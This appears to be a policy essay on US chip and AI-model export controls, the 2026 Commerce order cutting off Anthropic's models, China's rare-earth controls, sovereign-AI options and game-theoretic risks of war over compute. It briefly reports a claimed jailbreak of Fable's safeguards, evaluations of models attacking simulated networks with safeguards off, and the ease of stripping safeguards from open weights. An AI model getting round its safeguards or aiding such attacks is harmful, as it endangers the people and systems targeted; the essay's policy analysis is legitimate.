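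Splitting the work between sites won't avoid the limit if they operate as a single pool, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. A Chinese company could apparently stay under the limit, though, by renting 700 H100s from each of several independent operators. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it would work well enough for serving customers, since each copy of a finished model can run separately.

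BIS expects a company exporting chips to a data centre to obtain the centre's own checks on its users, including checks on whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. The rule exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that users see, if the parties file a report. The same chips could train a language model, so the exemption depends a good deal on accurate reports.

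Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a law firm analysis published by Legal 500, notes that BIS hasn't explained what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer. BIS also hasn't said which factors it will weigh in case-by-case review.

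The rule also sets up separate licensing for five countries where BIS considers diversion likely. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gets better terms because of changes BIS made in July 2026.

| Destination | Who needs a licence for advanced chips | Starting point for review |
|---|---|---|
| China | All buyers | Case by case up to about the H200 class; presumption of denial above it |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | All buyers except companies with a US headquarters or US parent | Case by case |
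| UAE | All buyers except where BIS has approved the recipient and every end user in advance | Presumption of approval |
| Any foreign data centre giving companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP | All suppliers, including those serving US-owned data centres | Case by case |

The rules somewhat favour American cloud companies. Amazon can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the new country licence as long as its supplier files monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for the licence and wait. BIS has a reason for the distinction, since it can punish an American parent company more easily. But a government in the region could reasonably conclude that a rule against smuggling also gives American firms an advantage in its own market. BIS has said it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their standing in the US export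 control system.

A third part of the rule closes another route, in which a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and hires a foundry outside China to make it. BIS already presumed that any advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless the foundry could show otherwise. The foundry or an approved packaging firm could do this by confirming that the chip had too few transistors to be one. The rule largely removes that option for designers from China, the five newly listed countries and certain others, so they generally need BIS's approval. The change also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

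### The doubt about regulating a service

Export law was written for things that cross borders, but a Chinese engineer can log in to a server in Malaysia and use its chips without moving them. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

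The new rule avoids the problem by regulating the shipment of chips to data centres. If a data centre starts renting to Chinese customers only after its chips are installed, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips don't move. The rule doesn't cover a Chinese company renting chips located in the United States, because those chips haven't been exported.

Many in Congress thought BIS needed more authority. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says a perceived gap in BIS's powers led partly to the bill. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that existing controls don't clearly reach chips rented through the cloud and that the Senate's version of the bill is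 too narrow.

BIS's 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now makes the bolder claim that this always included chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that read the rule differently to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about earlier data centres "contestable". That seems too mild, because although the wording can support BIS's reading, companies had two official opinions suggesting that rented computing was outside the rules. The requirement for future shipments is easier to defend because it still applies to the export of a physical item.

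A court may not settle the question soon, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging agency rules. The companies with the most at stake also need licences from BIS, so they have a reason to argue in written comments, due by 19 January 2027, before they consider suing.

### First reactions

The day after the rule's release, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but named none and called for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries accused the United States of departing from understandings between the two governments.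 Trump had left for Asia on the day of the release, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, so Beijing had a reason to object loudly without yet retaliating.

Malaysia had begun tightening its own oversight before the rule appeared. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said the week before that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Disclosure could help Malaysia obtain licences, because BIS says it will consider how well a country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials. But it won't help a data centre whose business depends on Chinese customers.

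Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure capacity in overseas data centres ahead of the rule, according to The Tech Portal. Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States.

### What the controls have done to China's supply

China makes few AI chips of its own, and Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. The controls don't explain all of this gap, since China's factories were behind before 2022, but restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory make it harder to close. These restrictions have probably limited China more than the controls on finished chips, which buyers have got around through smuggling and rentals and which Washington has relaxed.

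Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US government relaxed its controls by licensing the sale of nearly 900,000 chips to China. If they were all H200s and all arrived, they would add almost a third to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated in April. The number licensed is an upper limit on what these approvals could have added, because a licence permits a sale but doesn't require it. The buyer may not order, its government may discourage the purchase, or the seller may find a better use for the capacity.

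Renting provides less compute than that ceiling, but still a substantial amount. Forecasts had suggested that remote access could provide a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026, and ChinaTalk's estimate for November was about a fifth. A fifth of its April total would be some 560,000 H100-equivalents. The new rule will probably remove less than that, because BIS may license some data centres, the recommender exemption will protect others, and some users can move to smaller suppliers or to the United States. The administration's November rule could therefore take away less compute than it had agreed to sell under its December policy. It is hard to see the two policies as parts of one plan for how much compute China should have, though they aren't quite contradictory, because the rentals included Blackwell chips while the licences stopped at about the H200.

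### Does every chip sold to China leave American firms with one fewer?

CNAS argues that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American and allied buyers when factories are full, because each chip made for a Chinese buyer uses wafers, memory and packaging that could have gone into one for them. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, made the same argument in March 2026. The best evidence is Nvidia's decision that month to give American customers the capacity it had planned to use for stalled Chinese orders.

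The exchange may be worse for American buyers than the one-for-one trade in the slogan. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 carries up to 192. If memory is what limits production, a million H200s use as much of it as about 730,000 B200s, which would have roughly two-thirds more TPP in total. This assumes that TSMC could make and package the extra B200s, which is far from certain. The H200 also uses an older manufacturing process than Vera Rubin, so the capacity that makes its logic wafers can't simply be switched to Rubin.

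The claim holds for chips that compete for a scarce input, but not for H200s already in a warehouse. It will weaken when supply catches up with demand.

Supporters of sales to China reply that the revenue strengthens American firms and pays for research. That would be a good argument in an ordinary market. In a shortage, though, Nvidia can sell the same capacity to someone else, so a Chinese sale brings in extra money only to the extent that the Chinese buyer pays more. Scarcity therefore weakens the revenue argument, and the evidence in 2026 points to a shortage.

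A second reply is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep using Nvidia's software and buy less from Huawei. This argument has some force over ten years, because programmers' habits are hard to change. In the short run, limited production holds Huawei back much more than a lack of buyers. An H200 sold in Shenzhen is unlikely to displace a Huawei sale if Huawei was going to sell its whole output anyway. China's government also has good reason to support a domestic supplier after Washington has changed its policy so often.

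The most serious objection to the controls is that they only partly serve their stated purpose. BIS justifies them by military and intelligence risks, including weapons development and cyber-espionage, but TPP measures computing power, and some military systems need very little of it. A drone can recognise targets using a cheap chip, while a large cluster may only recommend videos, as BIS concedes with its exemption. Compute is a better guide to the risk from the most capable general-purpose models, which need a lot of it to train and to run in large numbers. The controls can therefore slow a rival's progress at the frontier, but they are a poor way to keep AI out of its armed forces. They also affect every Chinese hospital and games company that wants a large cluster, which makes it easier for Beijing to present them as an attack on China's development.

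### First call for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act, proposed in Congress in 2025, would have required chipmakers to certify, before exporting advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern, that they had first offered them to American customers. The Senate included a version in its annual defence bill that October. Nvidia opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final law in December.

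BIS adopted part of the idea a month later in its conditions for H200 licences. The conditions are weaker than a right of first refusal in some ways. An American customer can't use them to claim a particular batch of chips, and the production condition covers foundry capacity but not memory, which has also been scarce. BIS can also drop them more easily than Congress could repeal a statute. But they are stricter in that the cap of half the American volume would apply even if American buyers had all the chips they wanted.

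The Act's effect would have depended on how severe the shortage was. With American cloud companies ready to buy almost anything, a right of first refusal would have come close to a ban on sales to China, but this effect would have faded as the shortage eased. The Act would mainly have benefited companies that can already afford large orders, since a university that can't pay for a cluster gains little from being offered one first. The direct gain for German and Japanese firms would have been even smaller, because only buyers in the United States had the right.

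## Withholding access as a means of coercion

A government that controls the supply of something scarce can use that control for coercion or for denial. Coercion uses threats or penalties to change what someone else does. For it to work, the target has to know what the other side wants, believe the threat and expect the pressure to stop if it complies. Denial keeps a capability from a rival regardless of what the rival does, so there is no demand to meet. An export ban can serve either purpose, and one way to tell which is to ask what the target could do to end it.

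The American chip controls have mostly been a means of denial rather than coercion, since China could do very little to end them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the October 2022 controls to a wish to slow China's progress in AI. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that some commentators compared them to the Cold War containment of the Soviet Union. The main exceptions came in 2025, when chips became part of the bargaining over trade.

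American chip policy works more like coercion when it is directed at third countries. *Sovereign by necessity*, a draft paper from the University of Surrey (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), reports that the United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework agreement on a huge AI campus. In November, BIS warned that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion. This is also a coercive threat, since those countries know what they would have to change.

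It is hard to use the same export control both to deny a rival computing power and to bargain with it. If Washington sells China chips in exchange for a concession, it supplies some of the computing power it meant to deny. Beijing also has little reason to concede anything if it believes that the United States will hold it back regardless. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their algorithms, enforcement has gaps and a grey market is growing.

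### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the standard theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to form hubs, because each new member gains most by connecting where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. States have used SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, in both ways. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European sanctions, and the US Treasury used its records to trace terrorist money after the attacks of September 2001.

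A state can use either effect only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can make the companies there obey. According to Farrell and Newman, American agencies could monitor a great deal of internet traffic but had no comparable legal means of cutting countries off from the internet.

The United States meets both conditions for AI chips. Nvidia is an American company, the foreign direct product rule extends US authority to TSMC's factories, and BIS has decades of experience in licensing. The controls also give Washington good information about the market, because exporters now have to find out who rents computing time in foreign data centres. China has jurisdiction over most of the world's rare-earth refining, and an export control law that took effect in December 2020 gave it much of the legal power it needs to restrict exports.

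Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI models now fit the theory too, although here the hub is a few products and the cloud services that deliver them. Their main evidence is an order the U.S. Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June 2026.

### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a model with stronger hacking abilities, to a limited group. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

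Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. By midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, according to R Street, a Washington think tank. Customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its other models were unaffected.

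Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that with Lutnick's letter, the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model for the first time.

The legal basis was weaker for models than for chips. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreigner in every country. The order also treated using a model on an American server as an export, although BIS had not traditionally treated remote access to software that way. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible case overall and that its case was clearest for a model's weights, but the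 weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The government retreated in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable 5 stayed restricted (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic failed to do so.

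The order coerced Anthropic, which got its models back after making commitments, but it simply denied access to foreign users, since nothing a hospital in Lyon, for example, did could have restored its access. The order also became a warning to other developers. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary review process for new models. The commitment to report malicious activity also adds to the panopticon effect, because it gives Washington more information about what Anthropic's customers do.

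### The case for the order and its weak point

Officials defended the order as a response to a dangerous product. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an official complaining that the company had not taken the problem seriously. Lutnick wrote in his letter, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, that officials feared military intelligence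 services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. A source close to the company told FOX Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Kessler later said that BIS had acted on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order.

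Outsiders can't determine how dangerous the jailbreak was without the government's evidence. But even if Sacks was right, nationality was an odd basis for restricting access. A jailbreak works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one in Moscow, and a security team at a German bank needs a good defensive model as much as a team in New York does. The most likely explanation is that export law, which applies to foreigners, was the quickest way to get the model off the market. If so, allied users lost access because of the choice of statute, without anyone having decided that they were a threat.

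### How allies reacted

The G7 leaders met at Evian the following week. French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models but criticised a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, warned that American firms could lose value if they switched off access at will, and promised more money for French AI. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks about offering the most advanced models to allies through trusted partners.

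The European Union avoided a public quarrel and pressed for closer cooperation, as *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports. This was probably sensible for governments that wanted the models back and had no comparable service to withhold. But some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, warns that hosting data and computing in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not stop the United States from switching off an American service. It cites two earlier examples. Adobe suspended its software in Venezuela in 2019 because of a US executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

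Several American commentators expected customers to leave. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI, and CEPA argues that it will be hard to persuade others that the United States is reliable. Neither has data on customers who left because of the order. The episode lasted less than three weeks, and a company that has built its work around one model may decide to accept the risk of keeping it.

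The order concerned models, which can be cut off faster than chips. Access to a model can end in an evening, whereas a US ban on chip exports takes effect over years because chips already in a French data centre, for example, keep working. Rented computing time can be lost as quickly as a model, because the operator can close a customer's account. However, officials can target chip controls more precisely than model controls. R Street notes that inspectors can track physical goods by serial number, whereas Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

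### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are a group of seventeen metals. Some of them go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles, hard drives and chipmaking machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, so it too controls a chokepoint.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. The rule applied to exports to every country, and approvals were slow. By May, Ford had paused production at a Chicago plant because it was short of magnets. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva that month, but Washington then accused Beijing of holding back licences and restricted sales of chip-design software to China. In London in June, China agreed to issue licences faster in return for an end to the new American restrictions. In July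 the US government let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip less powerful than the H100, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was connected to the magnet deal.

Both countries imposed broader controls in the second round. On 29 September BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary in which they owned at least half. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value. China would review applications for advanced chipmaking case by case. Beijing had in effect copied the American foreign direct product rule and used it against the chip industry. Trump then threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent.

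After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its October controls and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries, both until 10 November 2026. The United States also halved a 20 per cent tariff. China's April licensing system stayed in place. Unless the two governments have extended the suspension, the wider October controls are back in force.

China's threat to stop magnet exports seems to have led Washington to reverse recent decisions. The United States postponed one new rule, withdrew others and allowed the sale of a chip it had been holding back. It has so far kept its main controls, those on Nvidia's best chips and on chipmaking tools.

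### When mutual chokepoints restrain and when they escalate

When two states can each cut off supplies the other needs, both have a reason not to. In 2025, the United States and China showed this restraint only after each had restricted supplies to the other. Chinese officials may have doubted that Washington would take the threat to rare earth supplies seriously until factories stopped, and American officials may have doubted that China would carry it out. A truce became possible once both sides had seen the damage.

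Rare-earth cut-offs also take effect faster than chip bans. Car factories hold small stocks of magnets, so a cut-off hurts them within weeks. A ban on new chips does little in its first month, because the chips China already has keep running, but over several years it can hold back a whole industry. Rare-earth controls are therefore better suited to coercion, and chip controls to denial. In a crisis, Beijing could do more harm quickly than Washington could, which might tempt American leaders to take faster-acting measures.

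Leverage of this kind also fades as the other side finds substitutes. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, while China is paying to expand Huawei's chip production. Mines, refineries and chip factories take years to build, so neither side can soon end its dependence on the other. But a government that expects its chokepoint to give it less leverage in 2030 has some reason to use it now, and doing so makes the other side build substitutes faster.

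The October truce was fairly easy to arrange because each government could suspend a recent rule with a signature and reimpose it the same way if the other cheated. It is much harder to bargain over restrictions meant to keep a rival weak. A state that believes it faces such restrictions sees nothing to gain by conceding, and it may look beyond trade for a response, as Japan did when it went to war after losing American oil in 1941.

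Escalation can also start with little deliberation. BIS issued the subsidiary rule while the two governments were preparing for the summit, and the June order to Anthropic went out without formal review by the State or Defense Departments. When one agency can close a chokepoint by letter, the other side has to guess whether the move reflects a national strategy or one office's initiative. A regular channel between the governments would help with this problem. Tech Policy Press presents the US–China dialogue on AI as a way for both to step back, though a dialogue can't remove their reasons for wanting the chokepoints.

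The rest of the G7 is vulnerable to both China and the United States. Matt Pearl of CSIS, quoted in *‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), thinks losing either Chinese minerals or American models would be catastrophic for Europe. Pearl read Macron's call to Xi before the summit as an attempt to show Washington that France had other partners. A few middle-sized countries do hold chokepoints, most obviously the Netherlands with ASML's lithography machines. But ASML depends on American components and customers, which limits how far the Dutch could use those machines as leverage against Washington.

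### Galileo and the building of substitutes

A state that fears a cut-off can build a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski consider satellite navigation the closest precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. China and Europe therefore developed their own systems, BeiDou and Galileo, and Russia restored its older one, GLONASS. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Europe went ahead despite decades of alliance with the United States because it could not be sure that American assurances would hold.

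Building their own AI would be harder for allies than the comparison suggests, although it does explain why they want to. Galileo offered its first services in 2016, well over a decade after European governments committed to it, but the delay mattered little because finding a position on a map is much the same task as it was in 2002. A frontier model from 2026, by contrast, will be out of date long before 2036. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Europe could also build Galileo largely with its own industry, whereas a European AI data centre runs on American-designed chips, so a country that no longer depended on Anthropic could still depend on Nvidia.

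Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index of national AI programmes in which about 70 per cent of the projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI chips each and will import the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier models.

They propose a layered strategy instead. Governments would negotiate guarantees of continued access, keep a fallback they can run themselves, pool computing power with their neighbours, train specialists and repair the basic security weaknesses that most attacks still exploit. The fallback would use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The parts that a country without frontier AI can buy are fairly cheap by industry standards, though the cost estimates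 are only rough orders of magnitude.

| Measure | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| National control of data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
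| Open-weight models adapted to a national language or field | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by global developers |
| Experts who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what is available |

Open-weight models have become good enough to make this worth doing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is the best-tested example. British and American government evaluators had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. In a separate test of exploiting browser flaws, K3 did not achieve full control in any of 41 tasks, while the best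 closed models did so in about twenty. A defender using K3 would have a useful assistant but could face an attacker using a considerably better model.

A government with a copy of such a model also needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together. At the spring's rental price of about $5 an hour for a B200, 64 of them would cost roughly $2.8 million a year, which nearly any government could afford for one installation. Serving a whole civil service would take many more chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip that AI needs. Poorer countries can still run smaller models on ordinary servers, and Gomes thinks open weights are one of their best routes to some independence. He also accepts that anyone who can adapt a model can remove its safeguards.

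Money won't always solve the hardware problem. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal control over AI systems from the practical ability to run them, which also requires electricity, cooling and fast networks. A government may own its models and data but lack a grid connection for its data center.

Governments could also restrict access to open-weight models. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and a coalition including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open weights. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from releasing their next generation of models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the models on their own computers now, because nobody can cut off access to a copy they already hold. This protects the access a country has today, but the stored models fall further behind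 each year unless someone publishes better ones.

They also answer the objection that June 2026 was an aberration. They argue that governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have shown that it works, and that ten days before the letter President Trump had already ordered a standing process for reviewing models before release. This argument is reasonable but, as they admit, rests on a single case. The quick restoration of access could equally suggest that commercial pressure makes a long cut-off of allies unlikely, since American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would lobby hard against one.

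Britain shows how far a rich country can get with this strategy. It has strong AI researchers and respected testing bodies, and it has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030. But its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The June shutdown affected British users along with everyone else. More spending at home would soften the effect of another shutdown, but to keep access to the best American models, Britain would need a promise from the US government that it could trust in a crisis.

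## Why a shift in access could lead to war

A government that can't get enough chips has a reason to bargain, smuggle or build its own, but scarcity alone doesn't explain why it would go to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it could expect to gain by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that any theory of war between rational states has to explain why they fail to make such a deal.

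In his example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30. The same reasoning applies to a limited supply of chips, which two states could divide or trade for something else. A worse shortage makes the chips more valuable relative to the cost of war, which narrows the range of deals both would accept but doesn't eliminate it.

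Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may hide what they know about their own strength, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

### Hidden strength

States know things about their own forces that their rivals don't, and they can gain in negotiations by bluffing. If both players in the $100 game were certain of winning, each would hold out for at least $80, so no split would satisfy both. Fearon thinks this helps explain the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it believed Japan would not dare attack. Japanese commanders understood both armies much better, but they couldn't correct Russia's mistake without revealing how they planned to win.

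AI could make it even harder for states to judge each other's strength. Estimates of China's compute are rough, and even an exact count of chips would not show what the models running on them can do. A government with a system that finds flaws in enemy networks can't demonstrate it without prompting the enemy to fix those flaws.

Better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. He thinks states often fight because they have concluded that they would rather fight a rival than satisfy it. If the United States and China exchanged data on their chips, they might avoid a war caused by miscalculation, but the data wouldn't reassure a state that correctly expects to lose its position.

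### Promises that a stronger state won't keep

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the usual commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The declining state may therefore start a preventive war while its chances are still good. Fearon stresses that it may do so even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. A country that fell far behind in AI might, for example, have to give way in one trade or territorial dispute after another without ever being attacked.

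Powell works out when such fears make war unavoidable. A state that is weak now but growing stronger has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could gain by attacking today. It can give up everything in dispute now, but for the future it can credibly promise only a share that it wouldn't later go to war to take back. If both offers together are worth less to the rival than an immediate war, the rival attacks. This happens when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two states save by not fighting.

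### A worked example

Suppose that everything two states dispute, now and in the future, is worth 1 in total. The declining state would win a war today with probability p and a war after the shift with probability p′. War costs it c. The weight of the future, d, is the part of the total value that comes after the shift. The declining state attacks if

p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p′ − c)

The left side is what it expects from fighting now, and the right side is the most it can expect from waiting. In that best case, its rival gives it everything in dispute until the shift, which is worth 1 − d. After the shift, the rival leaves it only what it could get by fighting from a weaker position, or nothing if it would lose more in a war than it could hope to gain.

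The table uses p = 0.5 and d = 0.9, so the two sides start with even chances and nine-tenths of the value comes after the shift. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift (p′ = 0.45, c = 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.415 | Peace |
| Large shift (p′ = 0.30, c = 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.28 | War |
| Large shift, very costly war (p′ = 0.30, c = 0.5) | 0 | 0.10 | Peace |
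| Large shift, guaranteed later share of 0.4 (c = 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.46 | Peace |

When war costs 0.1, the declining state attacks if it expects its chances to fall below about 0.43. When war costs 0.5, it does not attack however far it expects its chances to fall, because it would gain nothing by fighting even today. A guarantee keeps the peace by raising what the state will have later. In this example, any guaranteed share above a third is enough.

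The formula follows Fearon, who assumes that after the shift the rising state demands as much as its rival will concede without fighting. Under Powell's test, war is unavoidable in fewer cases. Suppose war would cost the rising state 0.1 as well. After the shift it would expect 1 − p′ − 0.1 from a war, so it has no reason to reject a deal that gives it that much. The declining state can keep the rest, p′ + 0.1. At p′ = 0.30 this is 0.40, equal to the guaranteed share in the table, so peace is possible. War is unavoidable only if p′ falls below about 0.23.

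Between 0.23 and 0.43, the outcome therefore depends on how hard the stronger state will bargain. It could promise restraint and would have no reason to break that promise by force. Below 0.23, its interest in avoiding war is not enough to make it keep the promise, and the declining state would need some other guarantee.

### What the example assumes about compute

The stakes in a conflict over compute are mostly things the two states would dispute anyway, such as territory, markets and international rules, rather than the chips themselves. Compute matters because it affects p′. The declining state could be China, if it saw the American lead growing, or the United States, if it expected China to catch up.

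The example applies only if a lead in compute turns into military or economic power. There is some evidence that it does. Models trained with more compute do better on tests, and the leading American models got further through a simulated network attack than China's Kimi K3. But nobody knows how much such an advantage would change the odds in a real war. If it changed them only slightly, p′ would stay close to p and the declining state would have little reason to attack.

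The shift also has to be large and fast. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. In the example, d depends on the speed of the shift. Even with p′ at 0.30, the declining state prefers to wait if more than a quarter of the total value comes before the shift. A slow shift also gives the state time to catch up.

Finally, the state that would lose power has to see the shift coming. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a better algorithm isn't, and a state that learns of its rival's breakthrough too late has no chance to start a preventive war. But a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to pull ahead would have the same incentive to attack as one that was right.

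*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that one state would attack before the other succeeded. In the extreme case, the winner would dominate totally and p′ would be zero. Even then, the declining state in the example would attack only if its cost of war were less than 0.4.

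Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and judge that the absolute probability of war is low. They think a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks) than to stop a rival from gaining one. If so, the attacker could be the country with the most compute. Nobody can check either judgment against past cases. A state might also try to sabotage a rival's data centres without starting a full war.

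### Giving a rival some of the chips

Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avert an attack by handing over part of what makes it strong. European powers did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain something in compensation. Chips seem well suited to such a bargain because a government can count and transfer them in any quantity.

Chips given to a rival also strengthen it in the next negotiation. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it didn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War, which both sides had wanted to avoid.

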